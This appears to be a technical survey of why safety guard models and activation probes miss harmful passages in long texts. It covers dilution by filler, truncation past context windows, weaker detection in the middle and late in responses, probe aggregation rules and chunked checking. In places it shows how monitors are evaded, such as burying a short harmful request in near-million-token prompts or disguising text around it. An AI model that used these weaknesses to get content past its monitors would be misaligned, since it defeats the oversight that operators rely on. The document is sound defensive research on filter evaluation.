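Attention, margin and recall all fall as texts get longer, so they would correlate even if none of them caused another. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities still vary together after removing the part of each that length predicts. They had 48 data points, one for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths.

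| | Correlation | After accounting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the needle and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and unsafe recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the needle and unsafe recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

If attention affects recall only through the margin, attention and recall should be almost unrelated once the margin is also held constant. Applying the standard partial correlation formula to the three figures in the right-hand column gives a remaining correlation of about 0.05, as expected.

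Chen and colleagues call this evidence consistent with their chain rather than proof of causation, because accounting for length doesn't rule out unmeasured causes. For example, better training data could increase both a guard's attention to harm and its recall. The link between margin and recall is also close to true by definition, since the sign of the margin determines the label. Finally, the 48 points come from six guards built on only three base models, so they are far from independent and the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

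An experiment that changed the text visible to the guards provides more convincing evidence. On unsafe texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, the six guards flagged 47.8% when the full text was visible. They flagged 70.2% when the team hid the filler and kept the harmful passage and the template, but only 24.0% when the team kept an equal amount of random filler instead of the harmful passage. Both changes shortened the visible text, but detection improved only when the harmful passage was kept, so shortening the input isn't enough on its own.

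The guards flagged 24.0% of texts whose harmful part was not visible to them, which is odd. Some of this is probably their usual rate of false alarms, which averages 16% to 17% at the two longest lengths. Some detections in the full-text condition may therefore have been unrelated to the harmful part. The 47.8% is also hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the same guards average 39.8% at 16,384 words and 28.8% at 32,768. The differences between the three conditions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

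### The heads that find the needle

An average over all heads hides large differences between them. In the six guards, the 5% of heads that attend most to the needle account for 28% to 52% of all the attention it receives.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in ordinary language models in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the model could answer only by copying from that sentence. They scored each attention head by how often the token it attended to most was the one the model was about to write. About 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for what they call a retrieval head. When they switched off around 50 of these heads, the models found less than half of the hidden information. Switching off random heads had much less effect. The same retrieval heads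 were already present in the base models, before any training on long texts.

This method wouldn't work on a guard, which writes "unsafe" and copies nothing from the needle. It may also miss heads that retrieve meaning instead of exact words, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. Chen and colleagues use a different definition, based on attention per token:

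selectivity = (attention to needle / needle tokens) / (attention to filler / filler tokens)

In the worked example, selectivity stays at about 20 at every length, even as the needle's share of attention drops from 95% to 6%. The team ranked all the heads in each guard by selectivity at each of the eight lengths, averaged the ranks, and took the top 5%. Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. The two groups of researchers use the same name for heads they selected differently, so the heads may not be the same.

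Safety training seems to strengthen attention heads that the base model already has. When ranked by their attention to the harmful passage, the heads fall in a similar order in each guard and its base model, with a rank correlation of at least 0.74. But Chen and colleagues found that at 32,768 words, the guard's top heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the base model's top heads. More attention doesn't guarantee better detection. Llama Guard 3's top heads give the passage more than twice as much attention as those of the two Nemotron guards, yet it catches fewer harmful texts at that length.

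To test whether the selected heads affect the verdict, the team multiplied their attention to the needle by 2, 4 or 8 and rescaled the weights to add up to one. In the worked example, a multiplier of 8 would raise the needle's share from 6% to 35%. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The selected heads clearly contribute to detection, but even the strongest boost recovered much less than the 22 points gained by hiding the filler. Most of the loss must involve other heads, or effects that extra attention at the decision token can't undo. An operator also couldn't use this method as a repair, because it requires knowing where the needle is.

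### Filler on the same subject

On SafetyNIAH, guards caught harmful passages slightly more often when the filler text was on the same subject than when it was random. Unsafe recall was higher at all eight lengths, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, and the difference was two to three times as large for responses as for prompts. Of the 15 guards, only gpt-oss-safeguard had higher recall with random filler.

Chen and colleagues call this priming. In their explanation, an article about poisons keeps the guard sensitive to harmful content, so it reacts more strongly to the harmful passage. Related filler could also make the whole text look riskier. In that case, harmless needles would set off more false alarms too, and the gain in recall would be less useful. Their comparison covers only unsafe texts, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

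She et al. seem to have found the opposite. For four of their five guards, documents relevant to the user's question changed more verdicts on responses than random documents did, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. They suggest that relevant text distracts the guard from the response. But verdicts would also change if a document made the guard more likely to flag responses. Both results could be correct if related text influences verdicts more than unrelated text does, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse. The effect is small in both sets of tests. On SafetyNIAH, related filler recovers at most about a tenth of the performance that guards lose between 256 and 32,768 words.

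## Detection at the beginning, middle and end of an output

A filter can miss a harmful passage because it never reads it. When a text is longer than the filter's context window, the software that runs the filter may truncate the text, and anything harmful past the cut can't affect the verdict. Even when filters read the whole text, they catch harmful passages more often in some positions than in others.

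### Text beyond the cut

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a prompt filter that can read only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 390 English words, and advises developers to split longer prompts and scan every segment.

Guard models usually accept much longer inputs. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* lists Gemma 2 as the guard's base model, and *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a context window of 8,192 tokens, or around 6,200 words. The user's prompt, the policy and the guard's instructions share this space with the response. If the software cuts off the end of a 16,384-word answer, the guard receives at most the first 38%, which excludes a needle at 50%. In an 8,192-word answer, a needle at 50% would still fit. A tester can recognise truncation by plotting recall against the number of tokens before the needle, because truncation makes recall drop suddenly at the same number whatever the length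 of the text.

SafetyNIAH's longest texts are 32,768 words, or roughly 43,000 tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a context window of 128,000 tokens for the base model of Nemotron Reasoning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser list a window of 32,000 tokens for instruction-tuned Mistral and Qwen-2.5 models from the families that WildGuard and PolyGuard are built on.

| Guard | Window of base model | Approximate words | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Recall at the longest tested length that fits | Recall, 32,768 words |
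|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 8,192 tokens | 6,200 | 41.5% | 6.7% (4,096 words) | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 32,000 tokens | 24,000 | 86.4% | 2.3% (16,384 words) | 0.1% |
| PolyGuard | 32,000 tokens | 24,000 | 91.9% | 74.4% (16,384 words) | 50.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning | 128,000 tokens | 98,000 | 77.2% | 14.6% (32,768 words) | 14.6% |

Truncation can explain at most the last 6.7 points of ShieldGemma's 41.5-point loss in recall. Its recall had halved by 1,024 words and fallen to 6.7% by 4,096 words, although texts of both lengths fit in its window. Recall reached zero at 16,384 words, where the texts are more than twice as long as the window. Half of Gemma 2's layers attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, which may have hurt detection in 4,096-word texts, but 1,024-word texts are too short to be affected.

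Simple truncation doesn't fully explain even those last points. If the software had cut either end of a 16,384-word text, needles at two of the five positions would still have been visible, or about 880 of the 2,200 harmful texts. At a 6.7% detection rate, ShieldGemma would have flagged about 59 of these, but it flagged no texts at all, harmful or harmless. The guard may have run past its context window and given the same answer to every text. Or a cut may have also removed the closing question, which comes after the response in ShieldGemma's template. Chen and colleagues do not report how they handled texts that were too long for a guard.

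WildGuard and Nemotron Reasoning also lost most of their recall on texts that fit in their context windows. Among the guards in the table, overflow could explain a large loss only for PolyGuard, whose recall fell by 24 points between 16,384 and 32,768 words. But Chen and colleagues mention running PolyGuard with YaRN, a method that adjusts a model's position information, to extend its window fourfold. If they did so throughout, all 43,000 tokens would fit, and overflow couldn't explain PolyGuard's loss either.

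### Late harm in responses

For responses, average recall across the 15 guards was highest when the harmful passage was at the start, and this held at all eight lengths. If position made no difference and the lengths were independent tests, this would happen about once in 390,000 tries. Recall was about as low at the end as in the middle. For prompts, recall was higher at both the start and the end than in the middle.

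Chen and colleagues summarise the effect of position in one number, the edge–middle gap:

gap = (recall at 0% + recall at 100%) / 2 − (recall at 25% + recall at 50% + recall at 75%) / 3

Between 256 and 16,384 words, the gap grew from 0.10 to 17.92 percentage points for responses and from 6.67 to 30.88 points for prompts. The near-zero gap for responses at 256 words is unsurprising, because many of the response needles are too long to move much within so short a text. The prompts are mostly shorter, so they are surrounded by more filler and their position can vary more. The needles also differ between positions, so chance may account for part of the 6.67 points.

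For responses, the gap is misleading because it averages a strong start with a weak end. If recall at the end equals recall in the middle, the gap is half the difference between the start and the middle. A gap of 17.92 points would then mean that guards' recall on harmful responses is about 36 points higher at the start than in the middle or at the end.

Two hypothetical guards show how much the gap can hide:

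| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Gap | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 66% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 18 points | 37% |
| Guard B | 48% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 48% | 18 points | 37% |

The two guards have the same gap and the same average recall, but Guard A misses 70% of harmful passages at the end of an output, while Guard B misses 52%. An operator worried about answers that turn harmful late should prefer Guard B, but can learn this only by looking at recall at each position.

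The gap can also shrink because a guard gets worse. When texts grew from 16,384 to 32,768 words, recall on prompts with the harmful passage at the end dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%. Averaged over prompts and responses, the gap narrowed from 24.4 to 17.1 points, mostly because of this drop in recall at the end.

Chen and colleagues note that unreadable replies complicate the results at this length. If those replies were spread evenly over the texts, they would account for only about 3 of the 24 points, because WildGuard, which produced the most, already had almost no recall. Truncation might explain more. A window of 32,000 tokens ends close to the 75% position in a 32,768-word text, so cutting off the excess would mainly remove needles at the end. Plotting each guard's recall against token count would show whether this happened.

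### Differences between guards

Chen and colleagues compared individual guards on texts of 8,192 and 16,384 words, averaging over prompts and responses. They sorted seven of the guards into three groups.

| Group | Guards | Result at 8,192 and 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in the middle | Nemotron Reasoning, GuardReasoner, YuFeng-XGuard | Gaps of 44.1, 38.0 and 37.6 points |
| Robust | gpt-oss-safeguard, PolyGuard | High recall despite the length |
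| Failing everywhere | WildGuard, ShieldGemma | Recall near zero at every position |

Nemotron Reasoning's overall recall was 23.6% at 4,096 words and 19.8% at 16,384, but it varied widely by position. Recall in the middle was 44 points lower than at the edges, so the model must have caught nearly half of the harmful passages at the beginning or end of a text and only a few percent of those in the middle. Context overflow can't explain the gap, because a text of 16,384 words fills only about a sixth of the model's window.

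The base model's design might contribute. Gemma 3 has five layers that attend only to nearby tokens for every layer that attends to the whole text, so in most layers the decision token can't attend directly to distant text. This could help explain why detection is better at the end than in the middle, but not why it is better at the start. It also can't be the whole cause of weaker detection in the middle, since YuFeng-XGuard uses full attention and has a gap of 37.6 points.

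PolyGuard is less robust than its recall suggests. At 16,384 words, it flags 74.4% of harmful texts but also 26.6% of harmless ones. A guard with so many false positives will often flag a harmful text without detecting the harmful passage, and these chance flags are equally likely wherever the passage appears.

Guards that fail at every position show only a small gap between positions because their recall is low throughout. Including them lowers the average gap, so the average understates how much position matters for the guards that still work. The comparison also combines prompts with responses, so a guard's high recall at the end of prompts could hide low recall at the end of responses. Anyone choosing an output filter needs each guard's recall on responses alone.

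### Why the start of a response might be easier

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between prompts and responses to the chat template, the fixed text and markers placed around each message. In their explanation, a guard uses both ends of the user's message to find the instruction when it judges a prompt, but relies mainly on safety cues at the beginning of the reply when it judges a response. An opening such as "Sure, here is" could be one of these cues.

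The explanation fits the recall figures, but no experiment in *LongGuard* tests it. The attention measurements combine prompts with responses and aren't broken down by position, so they don't show whether guards attend more to the start of a reply. The team also didn't change a template to see whether the pattern changed.

ShieldGemma's template also shows that markers alone are not enough to explain the difference. According to Google, the template puts the same kinds of markers around a prompt and a response, and the policy and closing question follow whichever text the guard is judging, so the end of a response has the same surroundings as the end of a prompt. The explanation works only if the guard has learned to treat prompts and responses differently. Results from ShieldGemma can't settle this because it fails at all positions in long texts.

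Another possible explanation is the way SafetyNIAH builds its texts. When a response needle is at the start, the harmful answer immediately follows the user's question, as it would in a real chat. At every other position, encyclopedia text separates the two, so the guard may not treat the needle as an answer to the question.

Training data could have the same effect. If few of the harmful responses in a training set begin harmlessly, as in the first one for HaloGuard 2.0, a guard may not learn to detect harmful passages that come later.

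Some simple experiments could separate these explanations:

- Put one harmless paragraph before a needle at the start. If the opening cue or the nearby question matters, recall should drop sharply, even though the needle has barely moved.
- Repeat the user's question just before a needle at the end. If recall rises there, the distance between question and answer was part of the problem.
- Present the same passage once as a prompt and once as a response. SafetyNIAH uses different passages for the two roles, so part of the difference may come from the passages themselves.
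- Train two copies of a guard, one on responses that begin harmfully and one on responses that turn harmful late. If training data causes the pattern, the second copy should have a much smaller advantage at the start.

### Evidence from general-purpose models

Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked general-purpose models to list the harmful sentences in a 1,500-token prompt. LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 did best when these sentences were in the first third, worse when they were in the middle, and worst when they were in the last third. When the sentences were spread throughout the prompt, the models' performance was usually close to their average across the three positions.

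This ranking resembles the SafetyNIAH result for responses, but Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested prompts, for which Chen and colleagues found strong detection at the end. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's task may explain the disagreement. The models have to list sentence numbers in ascending order, and they are better at estimating how many sentences are harmful than at picking the right ones. A model that wrongly lists several early sentences may stop before it reaches the harmful ones at the end. Asking for the numbers in descending order would test this. A guard that gives a single verdict wouldn't have this problem.

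Mistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better on the toxic and offensive collections when harmful sentences were in the middle than when they were at the beginning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that this is due to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of earlier tokens, but this explanation has not been tested. They argue that overlapping windows cover the middle more densely than the start. But in a model that reads from left to right, a token at the start falls within the windows of as many later tokens as one in the middle does. The window also has no effect if it is longer than the prompt, and 1,500 tokens is short compared with Gemma 2's sliding window of 4,096.

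The weaker detection that Chen and colleagues found in the middle of prompts resembles an older finding about language models in general. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers found models have more trouble retrieving information from the middle of a long input than from its beginning or end, which they called the "lost-in-the-middle" effect. A guard, however, must also judge the information it retrieves.

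Later tests of models' own safety behaviour give mixed results. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that most of the chat models tested were least cautious about harmful material in the middle of a supplied text, though Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo were exceptions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* divided the context into four regions and moved the parts of a harmful request among them. The rate of safe behaviour changed little with position, for example in gpt-oss-120b at 16,000 tokens. gpt-oss-120b belongs to the same family as the base model of gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the two guards that Chen and colleagues found robust.

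## How scores for single tokens become one decision

A guard model that writes its verdict combines the evidence inside its attention heads, where an operator can't easily change how much the harmless text counts. Other filters score every token and then combine the scores with a fixed formula called the aggregation rule. Dilution in these filters depends partly on the rule, so developers can reduce it by choosing a different one.

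### Probes

Many of these filters are probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a constant:

sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

Here xⱼ holds the activations for token j, w holds the weights, b is the constant and sⱼ is the token's score. A positive score means that the estimated probability of harm is above 50%. Developers fit w and b on labelled texts and leave the monitored model unchanged.

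Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate filter would take about 8 billion per token, or 21,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a ratio of about a million. The ratio depends on the size of the separate filter and how many layers the probe reads. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most customers who use a model through a company's service don't have.

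### Five aggregation rules

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several rules at Google DeepMind. For a text of n tokens, the main ones are:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Exponential moving average with a maximum | the largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = α × sⱼ + (1 − α) × Eⱼ₋₁ |
| Attention weighting | Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) × sⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) |
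| MultiMax | the largest sⱼ for each head, added up over all heads |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest weighted average of sⱼ over any 10 adjacent tokens |

In the moving average, α sets how quickly earlier tokens lose influence, and the team used 0.5. In attention weighting, the probe learns a second score, aⱼ, for how much each token should count. The last three rules normally use several heads, each of which is one set of learned weights inside the probe. The rolling rule also uses attention weights, but only within each 10-token window.

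Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. A harmful passage of 20 adjacent tokens scores 5 per token, every other token scores −1, and the filter flags the text if the combined score is above zero. The mean over all tokens is (20 × 5 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.88, so a filter that uses the mean misses the passage. The rolling rule uses the highest average over any 10 adjacent tokens, which is 5, so it catches the passage.

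A harmless text of the same length might contain one stray token that scores 6, such as the name of a toxin in a history essay. The plain maximum is then 6, which triggers a false alarm. The highest 10-token average is (6 − 9) / 10 = −0.3, so the rolling rule lets the text through. The table gives the results for all the rules, using one head. The results assume that tokens with positive scores have an attention score 3 points above the rest and that the rolling rule weights all ten tokens equally.

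| Rule | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Same passage in 100,000 tokens | Harmless text with one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.88, missed | −1.00, missed | −0.99, passed |
| Moving average with a maximum | 5.0, caught | 5.0, caught | 2.5, false alarm |
| Attention weighting | 0.74, caught | −0.98, missed | −0.86, passed |
| Plain maximum | 5, caught | 5, caught | 6, false alarm |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5, caught | 5, caught | −0.3, passed |

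With these scores, the mean detects the passage only in texts shorter than 120 tokens. Attention weighting works up to about 2,000 harmless tokens, then fails for the same reason as the attention heads in guard models. The moving average gives a false alarm because half of its value comes from the latest token. With α at 0.1, the stray token would raise the average only to −0.3.

The rolling rule offers limited protection against false alarms. Two adjacent stray tokens scoring 6 would raise the highest window score to 0.4 and trigger a false alarm, as would a single token scoring above 9.

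Rules based on a maximum also produce more false alarms as texts get longer, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a plain maximum would flag about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token texts but 59% of those with 900,000 tokens. Flagging a text whenever any chunk is flagged has the same weakness.

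None of these rules gives the beginning or end of a text special treatment. If the 20 harmful tokens keep their scores, moving them from the start to the end barely changes the result. Position can still affect the scores, because a token's activations depend on the text before it. They don't depend on the text after it, at least in models that process text from left to right. Adding filler after a harmful passage therefore leaves the passage's token scores unchanged, and any loss of detection must come from the aggregation rule. Filler before the passage can change those scores and also reduce detection through the aggregation rule. A tester can tell these effects apart by recording the raw token scores as well as the verdict.

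### Near-million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. All but one comparison probe were trained without long prompts. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set, which also contained no long prompts.

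For the long-context test, the team surrounded harmful requests with code repositories to create prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless versions contained ordinary coding requests and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt, far below the lowest needle share in SafetyNIAH.

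| Filter | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Moving average with a maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax, standard version | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
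| Attention weighting, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate filter | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% |

The results match the arithmetic closely. Rules that average over the whole prompt miss nearly all long attacks, while rules that take a maximum catch nearly all of them but give many more false alarms. (According to the paper's text, attention weighting triggers too often on long contexts, but its results show the opposite.) The MultiMax probe with 20 heads gave the most false alarms. Each head picks its own highest-scoring token, so a long harmless prompt gives the probe 20 chances to pick a stray high-scoring token, and the probe adds up the scores even if the tokens are unrelated.

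The selected rolling probe does well on both measures, but its false-positive rate of 1.23% is still high for a product, about 12 times the 0.1% at which *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its filters. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight in setting the thresholds, the selected probe's false-positive rate fell to 0.37%, but it missed 9.96% of the long attacks. The 20-head MultiMax probe still flagged 23.40% of the long harmless prompts, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't fully explain its errors.

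The long-context test is fairly small. The paper gives the number of long attacks as 436 in one place and 1,718 in another, yet all except one of the published miss rates match a whole number of misses out of 231. If the test used 231 attacks, the selected probe missed seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14. The 95% interval for the probe's miss rate would then run from about 1.5% to 6%.

The paper doesn't break these results down by position. If the three placements were equally common, there were about 77 attacks at each. The mean probe caught only two attacks in total, so it must have missed nearly all the attacks at every position. But the 28 attacks that attention weighting caught could all have been at the same position, as could the seven that the selected probe missed.

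On its own, the team's main measure, a weighted average of errors over nine test sets, would have hidden the failure on long prompts. Attention weighting missed seven out of eight long attacks, but its error on this measure is 3.53%, slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 3.71%.

Attention weighting can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. This training cut its miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%, but cost 22 times as much, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. In the worked example, a 20-token passage among 900,000 harmless tokens would need an attention advantage of about 9.1 instead of 3. Training a probe only on short texts does little to produce such a large advantage.

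All of these tests were on prompts. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on outputs to future work, and they didn't test whether a probe could flag an answer partway through. Dilution follows the same arithmetic in outputs, but the error rates may differ, because a model's activations could be different when it writes harmful code than when it reads a request for that code.

### Changing the rule after training

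Training a probe with one rule and then switching to a maximum for long texts can cause many false positives. Kramár and colleagues switched three probes to MultiMax, a maximum-based rule, at test time. The one trained with ordinary attention weighting flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts, while the two trained with rolling windows flagged 1.85% and 6.53%. The rule used in training seems to affect which tokens get high scores. A probe trained on averages can give a few harmless tokens high scores with almost no penalty in training, because the average smooths them out.

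The problem is even worse for probes trained to read only the last token of a prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested such probes on three models. They caught about 95% of plain harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of those surrounded by text meant to disguise them. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts. In all 279, the probe's score was high enough to flag the prompt at the request but had fallen too low by the last token.

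Taking the highest score over all tokens caught every disguised request, but it also flagged every harmless prompt from XSTest. This is weak evidence against using the maximum in general, because the probes had not been trained to score the other tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem in tasks unrelated to harm. Probes fitted on the last token did worse in all six comparisons when the maximum score was used, but according to the paper, this doesn't show how probes trained on every token would perform.

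Doda also compared each prompt's whole sequence of activations with typical harmful and harmless sequences. This method caught 97% to 98% of the disguised requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. But it divides the final score by the number of tokens, so dilution would probably be a problem in long texts. Doda lists tests that control for length as future work.

### Training on answers that turn harmful late

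*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides more direct evidence on outputs. Its probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4 and scores each token of an answer as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. Each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, which is a problem when an answer begins harmlessly.

Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph about pesticides, then one turns to dangerous instructions and the other stays harmless. The probe receives identical activations for both openings but is trained to predict "harmful" for one and "harmless" for the other. Ordinary training penalises errors equally at every token, so it pushes the opening's predicted probability of harm towards 50%. The probe then gives harmless openings scores that are too high, which is a problem if most answers with such openings are harmless.

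Anthropic's researchers made two changes. The first, logit smoothing, averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens during training, so one stray token has less influence. The second is a weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and the weight at position t depends on the smoothed score z̄ₜ:

weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ / τ)

The team set τ, which controls how sharply the weights focus on high scores, to 1. Positions to which the probe already gives high scores therefore count most. Suppose a harmful exchange has a harmless opening of 900 positions scoring −4, followed by 100 positions scoring 4. With equal weights, the loss is 3.6, almost all of it from the opening. With the new weights, the opening has only 0.3% of the total weight and the loss falls to 0.03, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty.

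The same weights also penalize false alarms heavily. In a harmless exchange with 999 positions scored −4 and one scored 4, the single high score gets 75% of the weight, and the loss is 3.0, compared with 0.02 under equal weights. This suits a filter that can stop an answer at any token, because one high score is enough to block a harmless answer.

The researchers tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the same 0.1% refusal rate, the probe with neither change let the most attacks through. Either change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. A window of about 16 tokens gave the best results, while much shorter or longer windows did worse. Reading all layers gave an attack success rate of about 1.4%, lower than reading fewer layers.

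These results don't show how well the probe detects harmful passages late in an output. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged the exchange at any point during the answer, even before the harmful part. They also cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens and didn't report results by position.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes with smoothed scores still flagged harmless discussions containing sensitive biological terms. They trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and added a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. On chemical-weapons tests with Llama 3.1, these changes raised a measure of detection at low false-positive rates from 78.9% to 81.7%, although results varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs.

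He and colleagues describe their method as requiring several windows to agree, but the windows overlap. Eight neighbouring 16-token windows cover just 23 tokens, so one short passage can supply all the evidence. This helps catch brief harmful passages, but a short cluster of technical terms can still cause a false alarm.

The comparison by He and colleagues also suggests that no single rule is best on every test. DeepMind's rolling rule scored only 70.1% on the same chemical tests. The plain mean, which failed badly on long prompts, slightly outperformed their method on one biological test set with two of the three models. The weapons exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, and the mean can work well when harmful content fills much of the text.

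### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade runs a cheap filter on everything and a more expensive one only where needed. In DeepMind's version, the probe passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

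In Anthropic's production system, when the probe's score for an exchange passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The two filters complement each other because their errors overlap less than those of two separate language models.

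A cascade can't catch harm that the first filter confidently passes. If the probe averages over the whole text, a short harmful passage may never reach the larger model. The larger model may also miss harm in long texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of DeepMind's long attacks. Even Flash missed more of them than the selected probe did, though it had fewer false alarms on long harmless prompts. On texts of this length, a second stage would therefore probably help more with false alarms than with missed attacks.

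## Checking a long output in pieces

Changing an aggregation rule requires access to a filter's token scores. An operator who gets only a verdict from a guard can still reduce dilution by splitting the text into pieces and checking each one. A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word piece. Chen and colleagues call this method chunked detection. They tested it along with a method that changes the guard's attention heads, and neither requires training.

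### Chunked detection

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a chunk size of W words. The team tried 64, 128, 256 and 512.
2. Split the text of L words into chunks that don't overlap. This gives N = L / W chunks, rounded up.
3. Give each chunk to the guard separately.
4. Flag the whole text if the guard labels any chunk unsafe.

A 4,096-word answer split into 256-word chunks gets 16 verdicts, and a single "unsafe" verdict flags the whole answer. The team tested this method on the six guards they had also examined internally: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard in strict mode and YuFeng-XGuard. The table gives their average F1 on SafetyNIAH.

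| Text length (words) | Whole text | 64-word chunks | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.71 | 81.47 | 81.92 | 81.70 | 81.70 |
| 1,024 | 73.75 | 79.86 | 79.90 | 79.20 | 77.78 |
| 4,096 | 59.76 | 79.53 | 79.77 | 79.37 | 78.24 |
| 32,768 | 40.21 | 76.06 | 77.36 | 78.10 | 77.54 |

At 32,768 words, chunking nearly doubles F1, from 40.21 to about 78. At 256 words, the unchunked guards do slightly better. That difference is odd for the two larger chunk sizes, because a 256-word text fits in one chunk and the guard should give the same verdict either way. Something other than the splitting, perhaps a change in spacing or line breaks, must account for about one point of F1.

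F1 also makes the results on long texts look better than they are. At every length, 58% of SafetyNIAH's texts are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 2 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.58), or about 73%. At 32,768 words, the best chunk size beats that by only five points. The next table adds the false-positive rates at this length. The recall figures for the chunked guards are approximate because they are calculated from F1 and the false-positive rate.

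| Method at 32,768 words | Verdicts per text | F1 | False-positive rate | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 | 40.21 | 15.8% | 29% |
| 512-word chunks | 64 | 77.54 | 34.9% | about 79% |
| 256-word chunks | 128 | 78.10 | 45.4% | about 85% |
| 128-word chunks | 256 | 77.36 | 57.7% | about 90% |
| 64-word chunks | 512 | 76.06 | 75.5% | about 95% |

The four chunk sizes produce F1 scores within about two points of each other, but guards flag twice as many harmless texts with the smallest chunks as with the largest. An operator who looked only at F1 would see little reason to prefer one size.

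### How repeated checks add up to false alarms

Let f be the probability that a guard flags a harmless chunk. It passes one chunk with probability 1 − f. If the verdicts are independent, it passes all N chunks with probability (1 − f)^N, so the probability of at least one false alarm is:

false-positive rate for the whole text = 1 − (1 − f)^N

A 32,768-word text has 64 chunks of 512 words. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless text of this length is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. To keep that chance at 1%, the guard could wrongly flag only about 0.016% of chunks. A tester would need to run the guard on about 19,000 harmless chunks without one false alarm to be 95% confident that its rate is that low.

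Chunks from the same text aren't independent, however. Suppose one text in ten is about the history of poisons, and the guard flags 10% of the chunks in those texts and none in other texts. The average rate per chunk is still 1%. With 64 chunks per text, the guard flags nearly every text about poisons and no others, so the false-positive rate is about 10% instead of the 47% expected if chunks were independent. When false alarms cluster this way, fewer texts are wrongly flagged overall, but almost all of them come from people who write about those subjects.

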